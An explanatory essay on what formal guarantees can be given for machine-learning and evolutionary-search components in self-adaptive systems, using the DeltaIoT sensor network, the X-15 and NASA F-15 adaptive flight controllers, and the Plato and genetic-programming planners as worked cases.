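# Formal guarantees of correctness and safety for learning components in self-adaptive systems

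## What is a self-adaptive system, and what would count as a guarantee about it?

A self-adaptive system is software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration or behaviour while it runs. For example, a cloud platform may start extra servers when traffic rises. Engineers build systems this way because some operating conditions, such as next week's load or the state of a radio channel, become known only after deployment. Many of these systems now choose their changes with machine learning, or with evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions and selects among them. Both methods can find good configurations quickly, but neither comes with a proof that the configuration it finds is correct or safe. A formal guarantee is a proved statement that a property holds, with a stated strength, if stated assumptions are true.

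### Two parts and a loop

Weyns (2020) notes in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems* that self-adaptation has no agreed definition, and offers two principles. The external principle is that a self-adaptive system handles change and uncertainty with little or no human help. The internal principle is that it has two distinct parts. The managed system does the work that users want done. The managing system monitors the managed system and its environment, and changes the managed system to meet adaptation goals, which are targets for qualities such as reliability or cost. A program that only catches its own errors lacks this split. The split matters for proof because engineers can model and verify the managing system on its own.

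Most managing systems follow the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, around shared knowledge), which grew out of the autonomic computing programme that IBM started in 2001. The monitor collects measurements. The analyser determines whether a change is necessary and estimates the outcome of each possible change. The planner picks one and lists the steps, and the executor carries them out. The shared knowledge consists mainly of models of the system, the goals and recent data. Each configuration the system could switch to is an adaptation option, and the set of these options is the adaptation space. The scheme has lasted. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) cites a large survey as evidence that industry widely applies the underlying principles, and *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) still sorts its literature by the functions of the loop.

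### The DeltaIoT network

DeltaIoT is a wireless sensor network on the computer science campus of KU Leuven, in Belgium, and researchers often use it as a test case. Small battery-powered computers called motes read badge scanners, motion detectors and thermometers. They relay the readings from mote to mote to a central gateway, where security staff can monitor the buildings. *ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes a version with 15 motes that communicate in cycles of 570 seconds, divided into two-second slots in which one mote may send to one other. The paper *DeltaIoT* (Iftikhar, Ramachandran and colleagues) lists 25 physical motes, and *Deep Learning for Effective and Efficient Reduction of Large Adaptation Spaces* (Weyns, Gheibi and colleagues, 2022) also uses a simulated network of 37.

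Traffic and radio interference fluctuate outside the engineers' control. Traffic varies because a motion detector sends packets only when somebody moves, and interference varies with the weather and nearby Wi-Fi. Interference lowers a link's signal-to-noise ratio, so more packets are lost. To reduce packet loss, the managing system can raise a mote's transmission power, which drains the battery, or change the share of packets that the mote sends along each of its links, which may cause queues elsewhere. Weyns and Iftikhar's goals are to keep average packet loss to at most 10 per cent per 12 hours and, within that limit, to use as little energy as possible. If no option meets the limit, the network falls back on a fail-safe setting in which every mote transmits at full power and sends a copy of every packet along each of its links.

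The adaptation space of the 37-mote network has 4,096 options. Weyns and colleagues get this number by fixing the power of each link at the level that current noise requires and then counting the possible combinations of link shares. The 15-mote network has 216 options. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) also uses a scenario with 4,096 configurations. The number of options stays constant during operation, but the packet loss and energy use of each option change from cycle to cycle, so the best option in one cycle may break the limit in a later one.

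### Where learning and search enter the loop

A learning component gets its behaviour from data, either before deployment or during operation. In DeltaIoT, it could be in almost any part of the loop. Weyns and Iftikhar mention a simple Bayesian learner in the monitor that updates the probabilities in a model as measurements arrive. In the analyser, Gheibi and colleagues use linear regression to predict the packet loss of all 4,096 configurations. The managing system then discards the configurations predicted to perform poorly and passes the rest to a verifier, a program that checks each one against a model of the network. This saves a lot of time, but a wrong prediction can remove the best configuration before the verifier checks it. Evolutionary search is used mostly in planning, where genetic algorithms produce new configurations or plans from old ones.

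The managed system can also contain learning components. For example, a delivery robot may use a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. Even if the managing system never alters that network, its mistakes still reach the loop, because the monitor receives data that the network has processed.

Much depends on whether the component continues to learn. Engineers train a frozen component once and then keep its parameters fixed. In a study that Weyns and colleagues review, Jamshidi and colleagues had their system learn a set of good configurations in advance and consult that set during operation. The neural network of Weyns and colleagues instead learns online. After 45 training cycles, it kept updating its parameters with the verifier's latest results in each of the next 230 cycles. The managing system also verified a random 5 per cent of the options it would otherwise have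 skipped, so that the new training data would cover them too.

Engineers can spend months on a proof about a frozen component, because the component they verify is the one that later runs. A proof about an online learner covers only the parameters it had at the time of the proof, and the next update replaces them. The drawback of freezing is that the component can't adjust when interference patterns change.

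### Correctness, timeliness and safety

Correctness means doing what the specification says. Weyns and Iftikhar ask, for example, whether the executor eventually carries out every plan that the planner composes. For DeltaIoT, another correctness question would be whether the analyser calls for adaptation whenever measured packet loss exceeds 10 per cent. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) adds that the required properties have to hold before, during and after an adaptation. The middle stage is easy to forget, but when the routes change, some packets are still waiting in the queues of the old ones.

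Timeliness means finishing before the deadline. The timings that Weyns and colleagues report imply that verifying all 4,096 options would take about eleven minutes, which is longer than a 570-second cycle. Vehicles have far less time. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a ground vehicle that runs the MAPE-K loop inside its control cycle, because a separate managing system would add too much delay on its low-cost hardware. The design gives up the modularity that lets engineers verify the adaptation logic on its own. Even without learning components, making a system faster can make it harder to verify.

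A system is safe if it never enters a state that someone has defined as harmful, and a safety guarantee covers only those states. For a vehicle, one such state is being closer to an obstacle than the distance it needs to brake. A system can be safe without being correct. A delivery robot that never leaves the depot is safe but delivers nothing. A DeltaIoT network that drops 12 per cent of its packets violates its specification but is probably still safe, unless its owners have defined an undelivered intruder alarm as harmful.

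### Markov models and temporal logic

To prove something about a network, engineers first build a mathematical model of it. A Markov model consists of a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which depend only on the present state. For example, a packet can be in transit, delivered or lost. Suppose, using invented figures, that each hop between motes fails with probability 0.04 and that half of the successful hops end at the gateway. A packet in transit is then lost on the next hop with probability 0.04, delivered with probability 0.48, and still in transit with probability 0.48. Once delivered or lost, it stays in that state. Let x be the probability that a packet in transit is eventually lost. It can be lost on the next hop, or it can remain in transit and face the same odds again, so x = 0.04 + 0.48x, which gives x = 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.077.

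Temporal logic is a notation for properties of whole sequences of states. Cheng and colleagues name two common versions, linear-time temporal logic and computational tree logic. Basic operators include G, "always from now on", and F, "at some point". In the example, G(lost → G lost) means that a lost packet stays lost, which is true of every possible sequence. F(delivered or lost) means that the packet eventually stops travelling. This fails only for the sequence in which the packet hops around forever, which has probability zero. Probabilistic versions of the logic can distinguish properties that hold for every sequence from those that hold with probability one. In these versions, the DeltaIoT limit becomes P≤0.1 [F lost], "the probability of ever reaching the state lost is at most 0.1", which holds because that probability is 0.077. A model checker is an algorithm that decides whether a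 given model satisfies a given property.

### The parts of a guarantee

Weyns and Iftikhar follow each guarantee with a note on its scope that lists the conditions under which it holds, a practice worth copying. A complete guarantee has five parts: a property, a model, assumptions, a strength, and the time at which it is established.

The DeltaIoT model, which is too large for a one-line equation, consists of two linked automata. One picks the links according to the configuration's link shares, and the other determines from the signal-to-noise ratio whether a packet is lost on the hop. Gheibi and colleagues analyse the model by statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from many simulated runs. They set the error to 0.01 and the confidence to 90 per cent. If the estimate for one configuration is 0.077, as in the small example, the full guarantee is as follows.

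| Part | In the DeltaIoT example |
|---|---|
| Property | Under this configuration, a packet fails to reach the gateway with a probability between 0.067 and 0.087, which is below the limit of 0.10. |
| Model | The two automata, with this configuration's link shares and the latest measurements of noise and traffic. |
| Assumptions | Noise and traffic stay at the measured levels until the next adaptation. Real radios lose packets at the rate that the model gives for each noise level. The motes apply the new settings. The model checker works correctly. |
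| Strength | 90 per cent confidence. |
| Time | During operation, in the current cycle, before the executor changes the network. |

The 0.077 is a probability about packets, and the 90 per cent confidence level means that if the checker repeated the whole estimate many times, at least nine in ten of its intervals would contain the model's true value. The equation for the three-state example gave the model's exact answer, so it needed no confidence level. The expected number of misses grows with the number of estimates. If the checker estimates all 4,096 options at 90 per cent confidence, up to about 410 of the intervals can be expected to miss the true value, and a planner that picks the lowest estimate will tend to choose one that is too low.

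The guarantee in the table is also weaker than the goal, because it covers only the time until the next adaptation, while the goal concerns an average over 12 hours, or roughly 76 cycles. The managing system therefore has to renew the guarantee at each adaptation, and sometimes it cannot. Weyns and colleagues found cycles in which no configuration met the limits. They counted a limit as met when the median over 230 cycles was below it, so almost half the cycles could exceed it. That is a reasonable way to report an experiment, but it measures past behaviour and guarantees nothing about the next cycle.

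The time of proof matters because a guarantee can expire. *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes evidence that engineers gather offline from evidence that the running system adds. It requires the evidence to be fully updated before the system starts operations that the earlier evidence did not cover.

Suppose someone switches on a Wi-Fi router just after the monitor has taken its measurements, and the chance that a hop fails rises from the assumed 0.04 to 0.10. In the three-state example the equation becomes x = 0.10 + 0.45x, and x rises to 0.18, nearly twice the limit. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model no longer describes the network. The 90 per cent figure therefore no longer applies to the network, and the proof gives no lower figure to use instead. More simulation would not help, because it would only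 give a more precise answer for the old noise level. The proof also provides no way to detect the change, so the managing system has to wait for new measurements.

This is common in DeltaIoT. *Dealing with Drift of Adaptation Spaces in Learning-based Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) plots the estimated qualities of all options over 180 cycles, and they spread widely. Noise can be treated as constant only approximately, and only from one cycle to the next. When a learned predictor chooses which options reach the verifier, any guarantee that the chosen option is close to the best available also assumes that operating conditions resemble those in the training data.

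## Why is a learning component hard to prove correct?

The DeltaIoT guarantee concerned a model that engineers wrote by hand, with states and probabilities they could inspect. Learning components rarely come with such a model. Five obstacles can block a proof about a learning component, and a component that avoids one may still face the others.

### Five obstacles

A proof needs a written specification. A sorting program's specification fits in one sentence, which says that the output must contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. Nobody has written the equivalent for a network that recognises pedestrians for a delivery robot. It would have to say which grids of pixel values show a pedestrian, including a person in a wheelchair and a child behind a parked van but excluding a face on a poster, and decide whether somebody pushing a bicycle counts. Engineers instead supply labelled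 images, which define the right answer only for those images. They can still specify parts of the task, for example that darkening an image slightly must not change the answer, but checking even one part can take enormous computing time for a large network. Some learning components do have an exact specification, such as the packet-loss predictor in DeltaIoT, whose output should equal the verifier's.

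A learning component's behaviour depends on data as well as code. Suppose a program predicts packet loss by drawing a straight line through two measurements, 4 per cent at noise level 2 and 8 per cent at noise level 4. At noise level 6 it predicts 12 per cent, which exceeds the 10 per cent limit. If a faulty sensor reports 5 per cent instead of 8, the same program predicts 6 per cent, and the configuration looks acceptable. Reviewing the code would not reveal this error, because the error is in the data.

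What a component learns can also depend on where its learning starts. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, describe a search that adjusts one parameter by always moving downhill on an error curve with two valleys. If it starts on the wrong side of the hill between them, it settles in the shallower valley, where the error is higher. Engineers can't prevent this in an aircraft by always starting from the same values, because the learner may have to restart in mid-air. The paper also notes that learning software behaves identically every time if given the same inputs and starting values. The difficulty therefore comes mainly from having too many possible histories to test, rather than from randomness.

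Good average accuracy does not bound the error on a single input. If the pedestrian detector is right on 99.9 per cent of 10,000 test images, the ten errors could be ten blurred frames or the only ten pictures of people in wheelchairs. The average is the same in both cases. A safety property such as "the robot never drives into a person" concerns every input, and an average gives very little information about the next one.

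Online learning replaces the parameters that a proof covered, and the new ones can break the proved property. For example, suppose a predictor multiplies its input x by a weight of 2, and its developers have proved that its output never exceeds 10 for inputs up to 5. A new measurement then shows that the right answer for x = 1 was 2.5, but the predictor gave 2. The learning rule corrects a fifth of the error by raising the weight to 2.1. The predictor is now more accurate at x = 1, but at x = 5 it gives 10.5, which exceeds the proved limit. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* that the tests have to adapt along with the system, and propose a pool of test cases that evolves in parallel with it. Such tests help to find faults, but passing them is a weaker guarantee than a proof. Control engineers have instead proved properties of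 the learning rule, so that the results cover every weight the rule can produce.

A component that acts also shapes the data from which it learns. Suppose an aircraft has two control surfaces, each with a true strength of 1, and the learner's first estimate for both is 0. If the controller always moves them by equal and opposite amounts, their effects cancel. The learner predicts no response and observes none, so it never corrects its estimate. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* shows that recursive least squares, a standard estimation method, can get stuck like this. With random variation of 0.1 per cent in the inputs, the estimate was still 10 per cent wrong after 10,000 updates. The flight controller that Tiwari modelled came very close to the case in which the estimate gets stuck.

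The shortage of data gets worse when the controller works well. Jacklin and colleagues point out that once an aircraft flies well, the controller changes its commands very little, and the learner begins to fit sensor noise. Engineers can deliberately disturb the commands, a technique called persistent excitation, but the aircraft then flies less steadily. They can also switch learning off when errors are small. Jacklin and colleagues regard both as ad hoc fixes that are very hard to verify.

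### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

Aircraft controllers partly avoid the specification problem, because "follow the pilot's roll command" can be written as an equation. They have faced the other obstacles since the 1950s, so adaptive flight control is the oldest well-documented test case for the full list of obstacles.

A controller multiplies an error by a number, its gain, to get a correction. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates. The right gain varies with speed and altitude, because a control surface has much more effect in dense air than in thin air. The usual solution is gain scheduling, in which engineers store a set of gains for each flight condition and the computer looks them up. Jacklin (2008) explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* that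 this is appealing because the controller at each flight condition is an ordinary fixed one, which engineers can verify with standard methods. But no table can list every way an aircraft might be damaged, so an adaptive controller changes its own gains in flight instead.

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The third airframe carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96. It raised each gain until it detected the small oscillation that precedes instability, then lowered the gain slightly. The method needed no table and gave a quick response at any altitude, but it always kept the gains close to their critical values.

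On 15 November 1967 Major Michael J. Adams lost control of an X-15 at 230,000 feet and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Barshi, Statler and Orr give the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01. After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 controller began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth at 26 degrees per second, the fastest they could move. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, killing Adams. The controller's gains should have come down as the air grew denser, but the oscillation kept them up. The controller was not the only cause, since the aircraft had turned far off its heading before the spin began.

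*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* describes the accident as the only loss of a crew on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, later reproduced the anomalous behaviour in simulation, using a detailed model of the MH-96 adaptive controller. The same aircraft had landed safully 64 times before. If those flights were independent and equally risky, they showed only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of loss was no more than about 4.6 per cent per flight.

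Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* quotes a NASA report that blames a "stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". A controller is stable if errors die away in its designers' model, and robust if they still die away when the real aircraft differs somewhat from that model.

### A stability proof for one parameter

The standard tool for proving stability is Lyapunov's direct method. It requires a function of the system's state that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system runs. For a pendulum with friction, energy is such a function. If such a function exists, the state can't move far from the target, and proving this doesn't require solving the equations of motion. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024) teaches the method before turning to first-order systems, and one such system is enough to show how the method handles learning.

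Let x be an unwanted roll rate. It changes according to dx/dt = ax + u, where u is the controller's correction and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the roll rate grows without correction. The controller applies u = −kx. If the designers knew a, they could choose any fixed gain k greater than a. Since they don't, the controller learns k by the rule dk/dt = γx², where γ is the learning rate. The gain rises as long as the roll rate is not zero.

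Now choose a target gain k* = a + 1, which would work but which nobody knows, and define

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

The first term measures the roll rate and the second measures the error in the gain. The rate of change of V is

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x² = −x².

The learned gain k cancels out, so V never increases, and x and k stay bounded. Barbalat's lemma then shows that x goes to zero. The proof holds for every constant a and every starting gain. It also covers every value k takes as it changes, so online learning no longer invalidates it.

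However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that k reaches k*, and it gives no deadline or fixed limit for the roll rate. This example is simple enough to solve exactly. The results below are for a = 1, an initial roll rate of 1 and an initial gain of 0.

| Learning rate γ | Largest roll rate | Final gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 11.0 |

The same proof covers all three rows, but if a roll rate above 5 would damage the aircraft, the slowest learner is stable but unsafe. Jacklin similarly complains about certification that a Lyapunov proof guarantees that learning eventually settles but not how fast, and that a controller that learns too slowly may be useless to a pilot in trouble.

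### Rohrs's counterexamples

In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed why fast learning is dangerous, even though it seems the better choice from the table. They took adaptive controllers with accepted stability proofs and simulated them on a plant (the system under control) that differed slightly from the one in the proofs.

The designer's model was a first-order system with a time constant of one second. The real plant also had a fast component, such as an actuator might add, which settled in a fraction of a second and barely affected the response to slow commands. The loop is stable for every positive feedback gain in the designer's model, but only for gains below about 17 when the fast component is included. A fixed controller set to the ideal gain of 1 would have had ample margin.

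The adaptive controller did not stay near 1. When the command contained a sine wave of about 16 radians per second (2.6 cycles per second), the real plant lagged it by half a cycle. This reversed the sign of the response, so a change that would have reduced the error in the model increased it in the plant. The learning rule drove the gains up until the loop became unstable. In another simulation, the command was constant and a small disturbance entered at the same frequency. The output followed the command well for a long time while the gains drifted, and then it diverged.

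The one-parameter controller has the same weakness. Its gain can only rise, because x² is never negative, and sensor noise keeps the measured x away from zero even in perfect flight. With the same fast component in its actuator, the loop in the table would become unstable above a gain of about 26, and noise would eventually raise the gain past that point. As with the Wi-Fi router in DeltaIoT, the proof is still correct for its model, but dx/dt = ax + u doesn't fully describe the aircraft.

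This was a serious problem, because every real aircraft has dynamics that its model leaves out. Designers responded with learning rules that ignore small errors or constantly pull the gains back towards zero. These changes help, but they require bounds on noise and unmodelled dynamics that someone has to justify for the actual aircraft. Jacklin reports that fast convergence in the presence of noise and unmodelled dynamics still produced instability, and that engineers found acceptable learning gains by trial and error.

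### What NASA's F-15 networks learned

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme put neural networks into a heavily modified F-15 fighter to help a pilot keep control after damage or a jammed control surface. The programme used two quite different designs, and its engineers tried to verify both.

The first design used one network trained in advance and one that learned online. The pre-trained network supplied the aircraft's expected stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft reacts to, say, a movement of its tail surfaces. A separate program estimated the same derivatives from flight data. The online network learned the difference between the expected and estimated values, which should be small in normal flight and large after damage.

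Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues published a Lyapunov proof about this online network in 2003. They proved that while it learns from a fixed body of data, it converges to a stable state from any starting point. An aircraft in flight, however, supplies a changing stream of data, and the change is greatest after damage, when the pilot needs the network most. The one-parameter example shows why the proof doesn't carry over. If a varies, so does the target gain k*, and the rate of change of V becomes

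dV/dt = −x² − (k − k*)(dk*/dt)/γ.

The extra term can be positive and larger than x², so V can rise. If a jumps because part of a wing is lost, V may jump too.

Liu, Yerramalla and colleagues therefore added two kinds of runtime check in *An Approach to V&V of Embedded Adaptive Systems*. Their novelty detector transforms data from normal flight, finds the smallest sphere that encloses the transformed data, and flags any new point that falls outside it. The transformation allows the boundary to be irregular in the original data. They fitted the detector to 800 points from 40 seconds of simulated flight. Their stability monitor computes four functions similar to V, each measuring how well the network currently represents the incoming data.

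They tested both on simulated failures. Each run lasted about ten seconds, or 200 data frames, with a failure at frame 100. In one run the left stabilator, a movable tail surface, jammed at 3 degrees, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface. The novelty scores rose after both failures, but more after the aileron damage. All four stability functions jumped at frame 100. They fell back towards zero within about 50 frames, or two and a half seconds, after the jam, but took longer after the aileron damage.

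These checks make up for some of what the proof lacks, but they give a different kind of assurance. The proof establishes in advance that learning will settle, while the monitor can only detect that learning has not settled yet, when the aircraft is already damaged and the network's output is least reliable. The detector also needs a threshold, and Liu and colleagues say that setting it requires sufficient testing in each domain. The checks were demonstrated on two simulated failures, which can't establish how often either would miss a failure or raise a false alarm.

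The second design worked more directly. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a conventional controller that computes surface positions from a model of the aircraft and then corrects the remaining error. The network multiplies sensor readings and control commands together, weights each product, and adds the results to produce an additional command in roll, pitch or yaw. The weights change in proportion to the tracking error, and a further term restrains their growth, much like the changes that followed Rohrs's work. In flight, the network learned only a correction for the difference between the modelled aircraft and the real one.

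Larson and colleagues state that a Lyapunov proof guarantees bounded tracking errors and bounded weights for this controller. But Burken and Larson (2009), in *Verification and Validation of Adaptive and Intelligent Systems with Flight Test Results*, say that the project tried to prove stability with Lyapunov methods and that the attempt "was not conclusive". The first statement probably refers to the algorithm under its mathematical assumptions, and the second, which matters more for a safety decision, to the aircraft that the team had to clear for flight.

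Tiwari used software that decides formulas about real numbers to analyse a model of this type of controller, and proved that the tracking error keeps returning below a fixed bound for any damage and any initial weights. The proof assumes that the network's correction always matches the effect of the damage to within another fixed bound, which is close to assuming that the learning works. A further proof covers the weights themselves, but only if the damage and the network's input products stay constant. The products include sensor readings and commands, so they change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres. Tiwari calls the constancy assumption strong and leaves weakening it as an open challenge.

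### Limits on the network's authority

Since the proof was inconclusive, Burken and Larson made the flights safe by limiting what an extreme command from the network could do to the aircraft. They assumed that such a command could come at any moment, because the network ran on a single processor with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four redundant channels.

The flight computers first checked that the aircraft stayed within an envelope, for example between 15,000 and 35,000 feet and between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and disconnected the network if it left. The pilots had asked for changes of no more than 2 g vertically and 0.5 g sideways from steady flight, but in simulation the check did not ensure this. When the team inserted a runaway pitch command, the check disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. A similar roll command never triggered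 the check.

The team then built a "floating limiter", which places a moving window around each of the network's commands. A command may change as fast as the actuators allow inside the window, but the window moves slowly. A command that keeps going in one direction soon reaches the edge, where the limiter slows it down, halts learning and starts a timer. If the command stays there for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the computers disconnect the network. With the limiter, the same runaway pitch command produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

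The team also had to check structural loads. They simulated demanding manoeuvres and inserted a runaway command at half-second intervals, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. They generally flew only in conditions where the loads stayed within 80 per cent of the design limit. In one simulated failure, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of the limit without the floating limiter and stayed well below 80 per cent with it.

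In some simulations of the most severe failures, the limiter disconnected the network within a few time steps. Compensating for a large failure takes large, rapid commands, which can look like a malfunction. To allow for this, the team widened the window during and after a failure, which they could do because they had chosen the failures themselves. An aircraft with unexpected damage would have to detect the damage before the window could be widened.

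In the flight tests the crew switched on artificial failures, such as a locked stabilator or a false feedback gain for the canards, the small wings near the nose. Burken and Larson report that the floating limiter disconnected the network 14 times. This shows that the mechanism worked in a real aircraft, but not how many of the disconnections were necessary. Larson and colleagues also compared a simulation with one flight, in which the left stabilator locked 7.5 seconds into a manoeuvre at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. When they fed the pilot's recorded inputs into the simulator, its angles and rotation rates closely matched those of the flight. The network's commands matched too, except in yaw, where they were very small. This single comparison supports using the simulator for that type of failure, but it can't show that learning will converge after every failure.

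The tests therefore left largely open whether the network learns correctly. The case for safety rested on the claim that even the worst command would do limited harm before the conventional controller took over, which is much easier to check.

### The gaps that NASA listed

When Jacklin reviewed the problem in 2008, no adaptive flight controller that learned in flight had been certified for civil airspace. The relevant standard, DO-178B, made no special demands on adaptive software. Of the 25 kinds of evidence Jacklin extracted from it, 19 were no harder to supply for an adaptive controller than for a fixed one. The six that were harder concerned performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life-cycle data and the overall certification plan.

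Jacklin writes that the requirements for adaptive controllers are often "only notionally known". Engineers specify a fixed controller partly by its gain and phase margins, which measure how far it is from instability, but these margins lose their meaning when the gains keep changing. The largest gap was the lack of a reliable procedure to verify that the learner converges to a correct solution in an acceptable time. Simulation can't easily fill this gap. Testing every combination of ten uncertain parameters, with five values for each, would take almost ten million runs, and certifiers often want failure rates below one in a billion. Jacklin also asked for better evidence that simulators are faithful, and for tools that monitor the learner in flight.

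Sixteen years later, *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reported tests of a controller that learned during flight in a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. The controller started with no model of the aircraft. It used sensor data to estimate how the aircraft currently responded, and reduced the tracking error through reinforcement learning, which uses a reward or cost signal to improve decisions. In the early trials, it began with 20 seconds of deliberate movements of the elevator or other control surfaces to give the learner informative data.

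The team flew 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023 and marked seven as failures. In two of the first four, the learner estimated the aircraft's response with the wrong sign, and in one of these the controller's commands were also reversed. Results then improved considerably, with 13 of 15 trials meeting the specification in December 2023, and the controller behaved similarly when the team repeated a trial. The two December failures were the team's only attempts at an exercise in which the crew extended the flaps in stages to 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. The controller had managed with the flaps fixed at 40 degrees, though its tracking was slightly oscillatory, so the difficulty seems to lie in changes that occur during learning, a case the 2003 proof had also left out.

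Some of Jacklin's gaps have narrowed. Konatala and colleagues wrote down 15 requirements, displayed the learner's data in real time, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination of model errors that most degraded tracking. This search uses computing time better than a uniform grid, but it doesn't prove that no worse combination exists. The requirements are loosely worded, with phrases such as "acceptable controller behaviour". The team did not test four of them: disturbance rejection, controller response, handling qualities and fault tolerance after an engine failure, even though fault tolerance was the main reason for building the controller. They also had to skip a planned simulation with the real flight hardware because no compatible aircraft model was available.

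Konatala and colleagues describe the theory of stability margins for adaptive control as still limited, and they report that the US Federal Aviation Administration has not certified any adaptive flight control system for national airspace. The European regulator, EASA, had published guidance on machine learning by then, but the guidance covered systems that assist people or work alongside them and excluded more autonomous controllers such as this one.

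## What can be promised about evolutionary search that runs during operation?

The adaptive flight controllers changed their gains or weights by a fixed rule, so engineers could at least attempt a proof about that rule. Evolutionary search produces whole configurations or plans, and it is partly random, so two runs on the same problem can give different answers. It is appealing because engineers only have to supply a way to score candidates, rather than prepare an answer for every situation. *Search-Based Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 74 studies from 2009 to 2019 that applied search to self-adaptive systems, most of which used it in the managing system.

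### How Plato reconfigured a network

*Applying Evolutionary Computation Techniques to Address Environmental Uncertainty in Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Ramirez, 2013) describes Plato, a genetic algorithm that reconfigures a network of remote data mirrors, which are servers at different sites that hold copies of the same data. When a link between two servers fails, Plato looks for a new set of links while the network is running.

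The first step is to encode a configuration as a list. With 25 mirrors there are 300 possible links. Each is on or off and has one of seven propagation methods, which range from copying data immediately to sending a batch every 24 hours. This gives 14³⁰⁰ possible lists, a number with 344 digits. That is too many to check one by one, which engineers can almost do for DeltaIoT's 4,096 options.

The second step is to define a fitness function, which scores each candidate. Plato's is a weighted sum of scores for cost, reliability and performance. The cost score is 100 − 100 × cost/budget. The reliability score rewards spare links and methods that leave little data waiting to be sent, and the performance score rewards low delay and low bandwidth use. Plato doubles the weight on reliability when a link fails.

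Plato then creates a population of candidates and improves it over many generations. Selection picks two candidates at random and keeps the fitter one. Crossover swaps a section of one candidate's list with the same section of another's. Ramirez illustrates this with four mirrors, A to D, and six possible links. Suppose the places in the list stand for the links AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. The parents 111000 and 100110 are both valid because they connect all four mirrors. Swapping their third and fourth places gives two invalid children, 110100, which leaves out D, and 101010, which leaves out C. Mutation makes a small random change, such as switching one link on or off. If it switches on CD in the first child, the result, 110101, connects all four mirrors.

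The algorithm stops after a set number of generations. Ramirez ran each experiment 30 times on a laptop. When only cost counted, Plato found networks with 24 links, the fewest that can connect 25 mirrors, for about half the budget. In the first few hundred generations, even the best candidates were disconnected or over budget. Suitable ones appeared only around generation 500, after about 30 seconds. When Ramirez then broke a link in such a network, Plato needed about a minute to find a good replacement, which is fast enough for data mirroring but not for a vehicle. As with the X-15's 64 safe landings, even 30 successes in 30 runs would be consistent with a substantial risk of failure, here up to 9.5 per cent per run at the same 95 per cent confidence.

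The fitness formula also allows a network to exceed the budget if it scores well enough on other criteria. A network that costs 20 per cent more than the budget loses 20 points compared with one that exactly meets it. If reliability has a weight of 2, ten extra points of reliability offset that loss. A large enough penalty usually keeps the search away from forbidden configurations, but it doesn't exclude them.

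### Evolving a plan that may fail

In genetic programming, the candidates are small programs, usually stored as trees. *Managing Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems with Plan Reuse and Stochastic Search* (Kinneer, Coker and colleagues, 2018) uses it to plan changes to a simulated cloud website. One example plan tries to start a server at data centre A. If that succeeds, the plan tries to start one at data centre B. If it fails, the plan tries A again. The plan has four possible outcomes, and each attempt fails with probability 0.10.

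| First attempt | Second attempt | Probability | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A starts | B starts | 0.81 | 1526.6 |
| A starts | B fails | 0.09 | 1137.3 |
| A fails | A starts | 0.09 | 1137.3 |
| A fails | A fails again | 0.01 | 987.8 |

The plan's fitness is its expected profit under these probabilities, 1451.14. Risk can change a lot while expected profit barely changes. Suppose that when A fails, the whole data centre is down, so the second attempt always fails too. The expected profit then drops by less than 1 per cent, to about 1437.7, but the chance of getting no new server rises from 1 to 10 per cent. If the owners need at least one new server, they should state that as a separate requirement.

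Kinneer and colleagues measured how close the search came to the best possible plan by comparing it with an exact planner built on the model checker PRISM. The exact planner took 200 seconds. Many settings of the genetic planner came within 0.05 per cent of the exact planner's profit in a fraction of that time. The setting the team adopted for later experiments took half a second and fell 0.29 per cent short. When the planners had to find the best trade-offs between profit and delay, the average error was 9.4 per cent.

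These errors are small, but they are medians of ten runs, so up to half the runs may have done worse. The team also chose the half-second setting because it did well on this same problem. More importantly, an error can be measured only where the exact answer is known. With four types of server instead of three, PRISM's standard engine ran out of memory even when planning a single step. The genetic planner handled four types, and later produced a plan for 16 data centres in about nine minutes, but nobody knows how far that plan is from the best one.

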